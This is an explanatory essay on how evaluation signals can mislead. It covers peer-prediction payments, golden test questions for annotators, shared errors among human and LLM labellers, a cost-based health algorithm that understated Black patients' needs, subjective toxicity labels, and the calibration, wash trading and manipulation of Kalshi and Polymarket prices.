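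The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Prelec introduced in 2004, can reward an expert who disagrees with the crowd. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. People earn more for accurate predictions and for giving answers that are more common than the group predicted. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) uses the question of which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. Suppose 70% say Florida and expect 10% of people to say Maine, while the 30% who say Maine know about the common mistake and expect 20%. The average prediction for Maine is 13%, but 30% choose it, so those who do are rewarded. In theory, answering honestly is an equilibrium under this method if the crowd is large and everyone starts from the same background beliefs.

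### When a shortcut pays better than care

Rewards that depend on other people's answers can favour a shortcut that everyone can take. Kong and Schoenebeck give the example of students who grade one another's essays. Half the essays are good, and a careful reader judges an essay correctly 70% of the time. Someone who checks only the writing judges its quality correctly 90% of the time, and good writing goes with a good essay in 80% of cases.

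Two careful readers agree on 58% of essays, and two people who check only the writing agree on 82%. Chance would produce 50% in both cases, so the second pair still agrees more after correcting for chance. A grader who checks only the writing is also slightly more accurate about the essay than a careful reader, at 74% against 70%. But the majority of nine careful readers is right about 90% of the time, while the majority of nine people who check only the writing is right 80% of the time, and adding more of these graders doesn't help.

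Kong and Schoenebeck's solution is to let graders also report what a less careful grader would say. A careful reader can usually guess the verdict of someone who looked only at the grammar, but the reverse is harder. Their mechanisms pay more for information that is harder to obtain, but this requires either knowing in advance which kind of information is harder or having many tasks from which to learn it.

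Peer scores seem good at picking out skilled forecasters when nobody's pay depends on them. Wang and colleagues computed five such scores on their 14 datasets and averaged the forecasts of the top scorers on each question. These averages scored between 0.221 and 0.230 on the doubled Brier scale, compared with 0.290 for the average of the whole crowd. On one dataset where the majority was right on only 62% of questions, using only the top scorers made forecasts worse, with scores of at least 0.522 against 0.473. These forecasters had already given their answers, so we can't tell from the test how they would have behaved if peer scores had set their pay. Lehmann considers the evidence on that question too weak to recommend the mechanisms yet, and blames their complexity. An incentive does little if participants can't see how their answers affect their reward.

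### Paying for correct answers to hidden test questions

A company can avoid much of the error from incentives by mixing in questions with known answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model a company that can't observe an annotator's effort. In one version of the model, the annotator answers properly with probability θ and otherwise tosses a coin. The company estimates θ from n test questions and pays a bonus if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The annotator knows this and chooses θ by weighing the bonus against the effort.

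If effort were fixed, the uncertainty about who passes would shrink exponentially as the company added questions. But a more reliable test also lets an annotator reduce their effort until they are just above the threshold. Liu and colleagues prove that the company's loss from not observing effort therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of test questions. Going from 10 questions to 100 cuts the loss by a factor of about 4.5.

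They then recruited 90 people on Prolific to choose the safer of two chatbot responses. Each person answered nine questions, two of which were tests, and could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by getting both tests right. For 45 people, the tests looked like the other questions. The other 45 saw the same tests with an added instruction to select a particular response. With the disguised tests, people who passed answered 92.2% of the other seven questions correctly, compared with 81.1% for people who failed. With the obvious instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%.

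The disguised questions separated careful from careless annotators somewhat better. The difference of 11 percentage points is small, less than one question out of seven. Both groups could earn the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show that the bonus improved anyone's work.

The way test questions are chosen also limits which errors they can catch. Liu and colleagues selected pairs on which a trained model was almost certain of the answer, because a test question needs a clear answer. An annotator whose shortcut works on clear cases will pass and may still get difficult ones wrong. Random checks avoid this problem. Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when it applies only with some fixed probability, so an organiser who plans to repeat just one of ten studies can reward honest forecasts about all ten. This works only if forecasters can't tell which study will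 be repeated.

### When the errors are not independent

If three annotators each get 20% of yes/no items wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of items. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) uses this binomial formula to decide how many people should label an item. Now suppose the annotators are comparing pairs of news stories, and all three read only the headlines because this earns the most per hour. If headlines mislead on 20% of pairs, each annotator is still wrong 20% of the time, but they are all wrong on the same pairs, so the majority is wrong 20% of the time too.

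An evaluator who already knew that each annotator was 80% accurate could tell these cases apart, because independent annotators would be unanimous on 52% of items and the headline readers on all of them. But the evaluator is trying to find out how accurate they are. Dawid-Skene would estimate error rates of zero for three annotators who always agree, whether they are perfect or all taking the same shortcut.

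Less extreme patterns are just as ambiguous. Suppose yes and no are equally common, and three annotators are unanimous on 52% of items. They may each be right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Or they may each apply the headline shortcut correctly 80% of the time, again with independent errors, while the shortcut is right on 80% of items. Every pattern of answers would be equally frequent in both cases, so no amount of agreement data could distinguish them. Yet the majority would be right 89.6% of the time in the first case and only 73.8% in the second. Dawid-Skene finds the hidden answer that best explains the agreement, which in the second case is the headline's answer.

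Language models that label data share errors too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared ten of them with a reference set of 1,133 pairs of responses. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.206, so the ten were equivalent to about 10/(1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5 independent judges. Models that differed only in the random seed of their training had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 models disagreed with the human label on 38 items in one dataset, though independent errors would have produced far fewer than one such item. Difficult items could cause this without any common bias, as the paper notes, and some of the human labels may be wrong. *JABER* (2026) assigns probabilities to two explanations of agreement, correct labels and shared bias, and updates them as new judgments arrive.

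A small set of verified answers can distinguish annotators who agree because they are right from those who agree on the same errors, because it measures accuracy directly. If three annotators always agree and are right 80% of the time, they have about a 1% chance of getting 20 randomly chosen verified items all correct, and a single mistake shows that they are not perfect. Measuring the error rate well enough to correct for it takes more verified items. If annotators upgrade 20% of benign lesions, an estimate of that rate from 50 verified benign lesions would typically be off by nearly 6 percentage points.

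Dawid-Skene can also start from verified answers. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark of labelled videos, keeps the known labels fixed and sets each annotator's initial error rates from their mistakes on those items. Its trusted labels come from five independent annotations each, so if all five people took the same shortcut, the resulting errors would enter the trusted set. A check that doesn't depend on annotators would avoid this, but Kong and Schoenebeck note that such checks are expensive, and that subjective questions may have no correct answer to check against.

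## The view that such signals measure something other than the truth

Dawid-Skene, surrogate scoring and the other repairs treat a label as an error-prone version of the right answer. Some critics object that a label may accurately measure something else. If three clerks add up a patient's medical bills for the year, they will agree to the cent, but their total measures spending, and the patient's doctor wants to know about illness. Social scientists call a measure *reliable* if repeating it gives the same result, and *valid* if it measures what its users think it measures. The clerks' total is highly reliable, but its validity as a measure of illness is doubtful.

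Removing noise from data can't help if the data measure the wrong thing. Suppose developers want to predict patients' need for care but have data only on costs. A model trained to minimise squared error learns the average cost of patients with given characteristics. More data bring the model closer to that average but don't reduce the difference between cost and need. Testing the model on new patients won't reveal the difference either if the test also uses costs. To detect it, someone has to measure need separately.

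### A health algorithm that predicted costs

Many US health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one widely used example. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the next. It did not use race. At the hospital studied, patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. Doctors received information about patients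 above the 55th percentile and considered whether to enrol them.

The data covered insured patients between 2013 and 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 were white. Outside researchers can rarely examine a commercial algorithm this closely. Obermeyer and colleagues had its inputs, its scores and the patients' medical records, so they could check whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill. They mainly compared the number of active chronic conditions, but also looked at blood pressure and laboratory results.

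At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Based on earlier medical studies, the difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30% difference in mortality. To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

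However, the score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs in the following year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The bias arose because Black patients had costs $1,801 a year lower than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Their costs were lower for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, including difficulty with transport or childcare, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. Because of this gap, predicting costs more accurately would not have removed the bias.

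An evaluator who checked the algorithm only against costs would have found little wrong with it. The Society of Actuaries used this standard when it compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one. The manufacturer's choice of costs was also defensible, since the programmes exist partly to save money.

To see how much the choice of target mattered, the researchers trained three new algorithms in the same way on two-thirds of their data. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They then looked at the patients each algorithm ranked at or above the 97th percentile in the remaining third.

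| Target of the algorithm | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions moved the first two measures by about four percentage points each, but it nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. Someone who compared the algorithms by overall accuracy might have thought them almost interchangeable.

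The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that errors of this kind are fixable, which supports the view that a distorted signal can be repaired. But the repair depended on a second measurement, closer to the programme's purpose, that nobody could have recovered from the bills with better statistics.

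### How an illness gets into a medical record

The count of chronic conditions is also flawed because it includes only diagnosed conditions. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, argue that health data measure both outcomes and patients' characteristics imperfectly, and that algorithms trained on them can reproduce or even magnify existing errors.

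A stroke appears in a hospital's data only if the patient comes to the hospital, a doctor orders the right test and someone records the diagnosis, often for billing. Suppose 2% of people in each of two groups have a stroke. In one group, 90% of them go to the hospital and doctors test 90% of those who go, so the records show a stroke rate of 1.62%. In the other, 80% go and doctors test 60% of those, so the recorded rate is 0.96%. A model that predicts the records perfectly will rate the second group's risk at about three-fifths of the first's, although the true risks are equal. If doctors then use the model to decide whom to test, they will test the second group even less, so fewer of its strokes will be recorded and a model trained on the new records will rate its risk lower still.

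Unequal testing on this scale is realistic. Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, found that doctors in Florida missed strokes about twice as often in Black patients as in other patients, mostly because they tested Black patients less often.

Payment can push the records in the other direction. Insurers typically pay for each test, so a doctor may earn more by ordering more of them, and may also gain some protection if the patient later turns out to be ill. *Are We Over-Testing?* treats this incentive, a form of moral hazard, as one explanation for tests of little medical value, alongside doctors' mistakes in judging risk. A patient with generous insurance could therefore end up with a longer list of findings than an equally ill patient with less generous insurance.

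If doctors underdiagnose chronic conditions as well as strokes in Black patients, the recorded difference of 4.8 to 3.8 conditions is smaller than the true difference. An algorithm retrained to predict diagnosed conditions would then still underestimate Black patients' needs, though by less than an algorithm that predicts costs.

### Labels with no single truth behind them

A patient either has had a stroke or hasn't, whatever the records show. A stronger version of the objection is that some tasks have no such independent fact. Whether a comment is offensive, for example, may depend on who reads it.

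*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. It argues that in subjective areas such as safety, toxicity and identity, the correct label is a distribution of people's experiences rather than an average. It cites evidence that annotators are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group. People who live in a region often consider an exaggerated depiction of it harmful, while outsiders may consider the depiction representative. In another study it cites, developers could choose the make-up of a "jury" of annotators, and changing the jury altered 14% of decisions about whether content was toxic.

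A larger panel doesn't solve this problem. Suppose 70% of one group and 30% of another would call a comment toxic. A majority of five people drawn from the first group will call it toxic 84% of the time, compared with 16% for five people from the second. With 1,000 people on each panel, the first will almost certainly label the comment toxic and the second almost certainly won't. The extra annotators remove nearly all the random error, but they also make the two panels more likely to disagree.

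Munir and colleagues call it a fallacy to treat annotators as "noisy sensors" whose biases a statistician should remove. If four-fifths of a project's annotators come from the first group, and they label many comments like this one, Dawid-Skene will tend to output that group's usual answer and assign the other group high error rates. The method cannot represent two groups that both report their reactions correctly.

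According to Munir and colleagues, workers who fear losing their pay may suppress their own view and guess what the client wants. Their labels may then agree closely because the workers made similar guesses about the client's opinion.

The review is better evidence that researchers often make these arguments than of how often labels fail. It looked for recurring themes and did not pool measurements, and its search terms included "epistemic justice" and "positionality" alongside technical terms such as "label noise". The 14% figure also means that 86% of the toxicity decisions stayed the same when the jury changed. Some of the review's recommendations also assume that labelling questions have right answers. For example, it favours recruiting people with direct experience of a subject partly because such volunteers have labelled more accurately than paid crowd workers.

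Högberg and colleagues apply a related argument to every reference dataset, including instrument readings. Each one depends on decisions about what to observe, which categories to use and who assigns them, so each could have turned out differently. One example is a popular dataset, based on a field guide, that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Whoever prepared it put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class, and the data no longer show which ones these were. This precaution makes sense for foragers, but if some of those mushrooms are harmless, scoring against the dataset penalizes a model for correctly calling them edible and rewards it for repeating the cautious label.

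Another of their examples is a model that classified the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. Its developers merged the types into five broader classes and trained a new model, which reached 92%. The higher figure doesn't make the second model more useful, because the five classes may omit a distinction that matters for landing a rover. Neither set of classes is the true one, and Högberg and colleagues argue that the choice between them depends on what mission planners need.

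These examples show that people could have built the reference data differently, but not that there is no fact behind the data. Whether a mushroom is poisonous does not depend on who compiled the field guide, and a toxicologist could correct the dataset. It is unclear what a similar expert would test to decide whether a comment is offensive.

### Checking a measure against what happens later

Defenders of reference signals reply that evaluators can test a signal's validity whenever the quantity they care about can eventually be observed. Mullainathan and Obermeyer did this for heart attacks in *Diagnosing Physician Error*. They trained a model to estimate each patient's risk and looked for cases where doctors' testing decisions departed from its estimates. In each case, the doctor might have made a mistake or noticed something the model missed. They used the patients' later health to distinguish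 the two, and found mistakes in both directions. Doctors tested patients at predictably low risk, who did not benefit, and left some at predictably high risk untested.

Philip and Ozkaya relied on the same possibility. When a doctor misses a stroke, that day's record won't show it, but researchers can often infer the stroke from what happens to the patient afterwards. A hospital could use such cases to find out which patients its doctors test too little, and adjust a model trained on those doctors' diagnoses.

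Checking a signal against later events is a good answer to the claim that nobody can tell what it measures, but someone still has to decide which event counts. In *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, slides for a talk on the heart research, Obermeyer asks which variable an algorithm should predict to detect a blockage in the coronary arteries. Candidates include a protein in the blood and a pattern on an electrocardiogram. Obermeyer presents this as a question about data, not physiology. Outcomes can also reflect circumstances unrelated to the quality being measured. For example, Obermeyer and colleagues point out that judging hospitals by deaths or readmissions penalises those that serve poorer patients.

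### Disputed labels and imperfect targets

Disputes about offence don't show that all labels are matters of opinion. If two annotators disagree about the date in a news article, they can look again, and one of them will usually concede. In the experiment by Chew and colleagues, some annotators later rejected their own answers, which strongly suggests that they thought those answers were mistakes.

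The same check can separate error from difference of opinion within a single task. Munir and colleagues report that disagreement about hate speech in conflict zones can reach 71%, and that discussion among local experts can resolve it by bringing out the context. An annotator who changes a label after learning what a slang term means was missing information, whereas one who understands the term, hears the others' reasons and still finds the comment harmless has a different view. A majority vote would treat the two alike. But discussion can pressure people into agreeing, so a changed label is only suggestive evidence of missing information unless annotators can give their final answers in private.

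Another defence is that a poor target may still do better than people working without one. The health-cost study offers some support. The patients who joined the programme made up 1.3% of the observations and had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions. Choosing the same number of people by predicted cost, the flawed target, would have captured 4.7% of the conditions, and choosing them by predicted chronic conditions would have captured 7.6%. Black patients would have made up slightly less of the group chosen by cost (17.2%) than of the group that joined (19.2%).

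However, doctors in the existing process had already received prompts based on the algorithm's scores, and enrolment also depended on administrative rules that the simulation left out. The comparison favours ranking patients by predicted cost over the hospital's mix of scores, doctors' decisions and administrative rules, but it can't show how doctors would have chosen without the algorithm. Even if they would have chosen worse, that would justify using the cost-based score to pick patients only until a better target was available, and it would not justify using cost to judge whether another algorithm had found the right patients.

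### Which tasks each argument covers

Everyone eventually learns the answer to a question such as who will win an election, so the validity objection applies mainly to the signals evaluators use before then, such as a market price that partly reflects a business's demand for insurance. Researchers can also learn later whether patients had a stroke or heart attack, though they may never find out about patients who don't return to a hospital.

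Sometimes there is a truth, but nobody can check it. When a surgeon removes a suspicious mole, nobody finds out whether it would have spread, so later events can't easily show that a cautious pathologist was wrong. An evaluator may then have only expert opinion to compare a model with, which makes the objection hard to answer in practice.

How much medical care a patient needs depends partly on how need is defined. Obermeyer and colleagues observe that health has many dimensions and that there is no single, precise way to measure it. Researchers can check a forecast of costs or of chronic conditions, but which one to use depends on whether the programme is meant to save money or to treat the sickest people.

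The claim that no single truth exists is most convincing for judgments such as offence, and even there it depends on how the developer phrases the question. "Is this comment offensive?" may have no answer that holds for everyone, but "Would most women in Nairobi find this comment offensive?" has an answer that a well-run survey can estimate. Once the question specifies a group, researchers can use standard methods to reduce errors from sampling, careless answers and badly designed payments. The survey can't settle whether a company should moderate comments by the standards of women in Nairobi, its advertisers or the commenters.

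## How far market prices depart from probabilities

Market prices are easier to check than pathologists' diagnoses or ratings of offensive comments, because almost every contract eventually pays out or expires worthless. Researchers can collect thousands of contracts that traded at 6 cents and count how many paid. Recent studies of Kalshi and Polymarket have found average errors from a fraction of a percentage point to more than ten points, depending on the subject, the price and the time left before settlement.

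### Why rational traders can produce a misleading price

*Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2005) gave the first formal account of how these markets set a price when traders disagree. In Manski's model, traders care only about expected profit and have fixed budgets, so anyone who thinks a contract is even slightly underpriced spends their whole budget on it.

Suppose 100 traders have $100 each, and a Yes contract costs 20 cents. The 20 traders who put the chance above 20% spend $2,000 and get 10,000 Yes contracts. The other 80 spend $8,000 on No at 80 cents and also get 10,000 contracts. Every Yes has a matching No, so the price stays at 20 cents. The price would be the same for any beliefs that put 20 traders above 20% and 80 below. The average belief could be 6%, if the optimists believe 22% and the others 2%, or 33%, if the optimists believe 90% and the others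 19%.

In this model, a price of m is consistent with any average belief between m² and 2m − m². That range is 0.4% to 11.6% at 6 cents, 4% to 36% at 20 cents, and 25% to 75% at 50 cents.

*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), an early reply on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called Manski's argument something of a red herring. It reasoned that defenders of markets claim prices predict events well, and Manski had not shown that any other way of combining traders' information would predict them better. This is a fair answer, but it means that only measurement can show how accurate prices are.

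Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied with more cautious traders, who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. At price m, a trader with wealth y and belief q then buys

y(q − m) / (m(1 − m))

A trader with log utility, wealth w and belief q who faces a price m buys w(q − m)/(m(1 − m)) Yes contracts, where a negative number means buying No. With $100 and a belief of 30%, this trader spends $12.50 at a price of 20 cents, whereas Manski's trader would spend the full $100. Because demand is proportional to q − m, purchases of Yes and No balance when m equals the wealth-weighted average belief.

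With other degrees of caution, the price differs from the average belief, but usually not by much. Wolfers and Zitzewitz simulated traders whose beliefs were spread evenly over 10 percentage points, and the price was typically within about a point of the average belief. The gap grew when beliefs were more dispersed, and it was largest for prices near zero or $1. Prices moved towards 50 cents when traders were bolder and towards the extremes when they were more cautious. In data from a football forecasting contest with about 1,320 players per game, market prices were close to the players' average belief and slightly more extreme. Wolfers and Zitzewitz concluded that Manski had described a worst case.

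Their model assumes that the event affects traders' wealth only through the market, so it leaves out businesses that buy Yes as insurance against the event. If the traders who sell to them want compensation for the risk, these purchases can keep the price too high.

Betting for fun need not distort the price. If everyone agrees on the chance and wants only some excitement, nobody has a reason to overpay for a bet. But when more people enjoy backing one side, such as a popular baseball team, the price stays accurate only if enough other traders take the opposite side.

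Long contracts also tie up money. Suppose an event has a 97% chance, the contract pays out in a year, and the same money would earn 5% elsewhere. A Yes contract is worth 97/1.05 = 92.4 cents today, and a No contract is worth 3/1.05 = 2.9 cents. An informed trader buys Yes only below 92.4 cents, and buys No only when Yes costs more than 97.1 cents. The price can stay anywhere between those two values, and nearly all of that range is below the true 97%. Fees widen the range, while interest on traders' stakes would narrow it. According to Bürgi and colleagues, Page and Clemen found that longshots on Intrade, an earlier exchange, were overpriced in contracts far from closing, but found no significant error in contracts close to closing.

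### The favourite-longshot bias on Kalshi and Polymarket

In the *favourite-longshot bias*, bets on unlikely outcomes cost too much and bets on likely ones too little. Bürgi and colleagues tested for it on Kalshi using 313,972 prices from 46,282 contracts, covering 2021 to April 2025. For each contract with at least $1,000 of trading, they took the last price before closing and earlier prices at 24-hour intervals, up to ten days back.

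Buyers of contracts priced at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, after fees. Buyers of contracts priced above 50 cents earned a small profit. About two-thirds of prices were at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents, so the bias affects the price ranges where most contracts trade.

Makers, who post offers and wait, lost 9.6% on the average contract, while takers, who accept those offers, lost 31.5%. Both groups did worst on cheap contracts, so impatience to trade can't be the whole explanation. Bürgi and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a model in which traders slightly overestimate small chances, judging a 5% chance to be about 9% on average. Without that misjudgement, the model predicted that makers would profit most on cheap contracts, where they actually did worst.

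Traders who posted offers for contracts priced at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average, so someone could in principle profit from the bias. But the standard deviation of their returns was 33%, and most Kalshi markets are too small to attract professional investors. The bias was present even in the most heavily traded fifth of contracts. It was weaker in early 2025 than in 2024, which may mean that traders are learning.

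In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) calculated what purchases on Polymarket would have earned if the buyers had held them until settlement. Their data covered 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3% of the money spent, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 47% to a gain of 8%. Purchases at 90 cents or more earned 0.8%.

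Longshots lost 6.3% on average when every contract counted equally, but gained 4.1% when every event counted equally. An event on Polymarket is a group of related contracts, such as an election with one contract for each candidate. Longshot returns tended to be worse in events with many contracts and in events that attracted a lot of longshot money. A benchmark that samples contracts at random will therefore have a different bias from one that takes one contract per event.

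These returns make the errors look larger than they are for someone who reads prices as probabilities. The average longshot token cost about 1.2 cents, so the 19.3% loss corresponds to an error of only 0.23 percentage points. A forecast with an error that small has almost the same Brier score as a correct one.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also found little support for fees or tied-up cash as explanations for the bias. Longshots lost money even in markets with no reported fees, so fees can't be the only cause. In some events, Polymarket lets traders use the same collateral for several related contracts, which ties up less cash. If tied-up cash caused the bias, longshots should have lost less in those events, but they lost more (25.8% compared with 9.8%). However, the two groups contained different events and might have differed in other ways.

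### How the error changes with subject and time

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared 353 million trades on 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts up to the end of 2025. For each subject and time to settlement, Le fitted

logit(chance of Yes) = a + b × logit(price),

where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)). Perfect calibration means a = 0 and b = 1. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, which is the favourite-longshot pattern. If b is below 1, prices are too extreme. The intercept a captures a general tendency for Yes to be too cheap or too expensive. On Kalshi, the slopes b included the following:

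| Subject | Last hour | 2 days to 1 week before | Over a month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

Polymarket's average slope is also higher for politics (1.45) than for sports or crypto (both 1.06). Le suggests that traders with strong, opposing convictions may keep political prices near 50%, but the data can't establish the cause.

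Large trades should carry more information if people stake more when they know more. In Kalshi's political markets, however, trades of more than 100 contracts had a slope of 1.74, compared with 1.19 for trades of a single contract. On Polymarket, the difference was smaller and could not be distinguished from noise once Le accounted for many trades coming from the same market.

The political figures are less certain than you would expect from the number of trades, because thousands of trades on one election share a single result and Le's Kalshi data contain only about 850 political events. Le estimates that roughly half the variation in slopes across subjects, times and trade sizes is noise. Bürgi and colleagues found that politics had one of the weaker favourite-longshot patterns, but they stopped ten days before closing and counted each contract once a day. Le's slopes cover longer periods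 and give more weight to heavily traded contracts, so a few big elections may account for part of the difference.

Sports prices seem accurate for much of a game. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, studied 23 million Kalshi trades on US basketball, baseball and ice hockey games from March to May 2026. In hockey, prices from four hours to 30 minutes before closing almost matched how often contracts won. In the last ten minutes, contracts priced at 10 to 40 cents almost never won.

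The leading side was too cheap, which doesn't fit Moshrefi's suggestion that traders with losing positions pay too much for it as insurance. Much of the pattern could come from the way the study groups trades. It counts time backwards from the end of the game, which traders can't know in advance. A hockey team that is a goal behind usually has to force overtime to win. If it scores, the game continues, and trades from just before the goal may no longer fall within the last ten minutes. The trades that remain in that window then come mainly from games in which the trailing team failed to score. This would also explain why the distortion was strongest in hockey.

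Moshrefi found a separate problem with parlays, contracts that pay only if several results all occur. Even when the prices for individual games were accurate, parlays across different games cost more than the product of those prices, and the excess grew with the number of games.

Temperature markets have the opposite problem late in trading. *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) covers 2,189 markets on the daily maximum temperature in ten cities. Two days before the daily peak, contracts priced below 10 cents were about 0.9 points too expensive. Six hours before the peak, contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents were about 10 points too expensive. Traders had become too confident in the leading temperature range, which fits Le's low slope for weather in the final hours.

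### Recalibrating a price

Once someone has estimated a and b from past contracts, they can convert a new price m into a corrected probability. If a is zero, the formula is

p = mᵇ / (mᵇ + (1 − m)ᵇ).

For a political contract at 70 cents, a few days before settlement, Le uses b = 1.83 and gets 83%. Applying three of Le's slopes to the same prices shows why a single correction won't do:

| Price | Politics, 2 days to 1 week before | Sports, 2 days to 1 week before | Weather, last hour |
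|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cents | 0.6% | 5.4% | 13.0% |
| 30 cents | 17.5% | 29.3% | 35.8% |
| 70 cents | 82.5% | 70.7% | 64.2% |

These figures use *a* = 0, although Le warns that a real correction should include *a*. Even so, the political correction would make late weather prices much worse, because they are already too extreme and it would push them further in that direction. A correction averaged over all subjects would depend on the mixture of contracts in the data. It would barely improve political prices and could make sports prices less accurate.

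Dividing the data more finely makes a and b harder to estimate, because each group contains fewer independent events. Le's model also predicted slopes poorly for a subject left out of the data, so an evaluator can't safely apply a correction from other subjects to a new kind of question.

The correction also has to work on future contracts. Qiu and Qiu fitted a flexible curve to temperature markets from December to May and applied it to those from July. The scores improved slightly, but no improvement was statistically significant. Most of the contracts were already close to calibrated, so correcting the few overpriced favourites hardly changed the total score. The 2025 figures are weak evidence that the Kalshi bias is fading. If it is, a correction based on old prices could overshoot.

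### Wash trading and deliberate price moves

Some trading has nothing to do with the event. In a *wash trade*, someone trades with themselves or an accomplice to make the market look active. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied Polymarket during a period when it charged no transaction fees and did not verify users' identities, which made wash trading cheap. Users also expected Polymarket to distribute a new cryptocurrency, possibly in proportion to their past trading.

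Sirolly and colleagues gave each account a starting score based on how often it closed its positions instead of holding them. They then repeatedly averaged each account's score with those of its trading partners until the scores stabilized. Ordinary traders may also close positions quickly, but wash traders do so mostly with one another, so their scores stay high. The method classified nearly 25% of Polymarket's volume up to October 2025 as likely wash trading. The weekly share peaked near 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and returned to about 20% by early October.

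Other estimates of wash trading differ widely. The analytics firm Chaos Labs put the share at about a third of volume in the 2024 presidential market, as Fortune (2024) reported. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) applied the method of Sirolly and colleagues to contracts on whether events would happen by a deadline, and flagged 13.8% of traded shares. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) found a median of 0.97% across 600 markets, but this is a lower bound because it looked only for accounts that traded with themselves or immediately reversed a trade. Nobody has a confirmed list of wash trades to check these figures against.

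Wash trading probably distorts volume far more than price, because two accounts passing contracts back and forth at the market price don't change it. Sirolly and colleagues flagged 45% of sports volume on Polymarket as wash trading, yet Le found sports prices there close to calibrated. The danger is that people take high volume as evidence that a price reflects many traders' views. Levy, for example, chose training questions by their trading volume on Polymarket, which wash trading could have inflated.

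In a quiet market, a trader can deliberately change the price cheaply. For example, when Kalshi displayed the contract on US inflation at 28%, a trader could have raised the displayed figure to 33% for about $34 before fees, by buying all the Yes contracts on offer at 32 cents and one more at 33. Keeping it there would have cost more, because other traders could respond. But if a benchmark records the last price at a fixed time, one trade just before then is enough to make the recorded number wrong.

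Politicians have long bet on themselves to look more likely to win. It is hard to judge from past cases how well this works, because nobody knows what the price would otherwise have been. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) avoided this problem in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* by running an experiment on Manifold, a platform that mainly used play money. They randomly assigned each of 817 markets to receive a bet that raised the price by 5 percentage points, a bet that lowered it by 5 points, or no bet.

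Other traders reversed part of the price change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders, more activity or a matching market on another platform were harder to manipulate. That makes sense if traders treat the price as evidence. When they have little other information, they may assume a manipulated price reflects what someone else knows.

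In an earlier racetrack experiment that Rasooly and Rozzi discuss, the effect of large bets vanished within about 20 minutes. But the experimenter cancelled those bets before the race, and horse-racing bettors have much more experience of similar events than Manifold traders do. Big markets on Kalshi or Polymarket probably recover faster than the average Manifold market, though Rasooly and Rozzi did not test them. A price shock of 5 points may last longer than one of 30, because other traders would find the larger one less believable.

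### Real money, play money and points

Benchmarks often combine these sources. ForecastBench, for example, takes questions from Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus, where forecasters submit probabilities instead of trading.

Market prices can be accurate even when traders use play money. Rasooly and Rozzi found Manifold's prices well calibrated and about as accurate as those of more traditional markets. At the time of their experiment, Manifold users could donate winnings to charity and also competed for places on leaderboards. When Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars, the results were broadly similar, and prices could still be manipulated.

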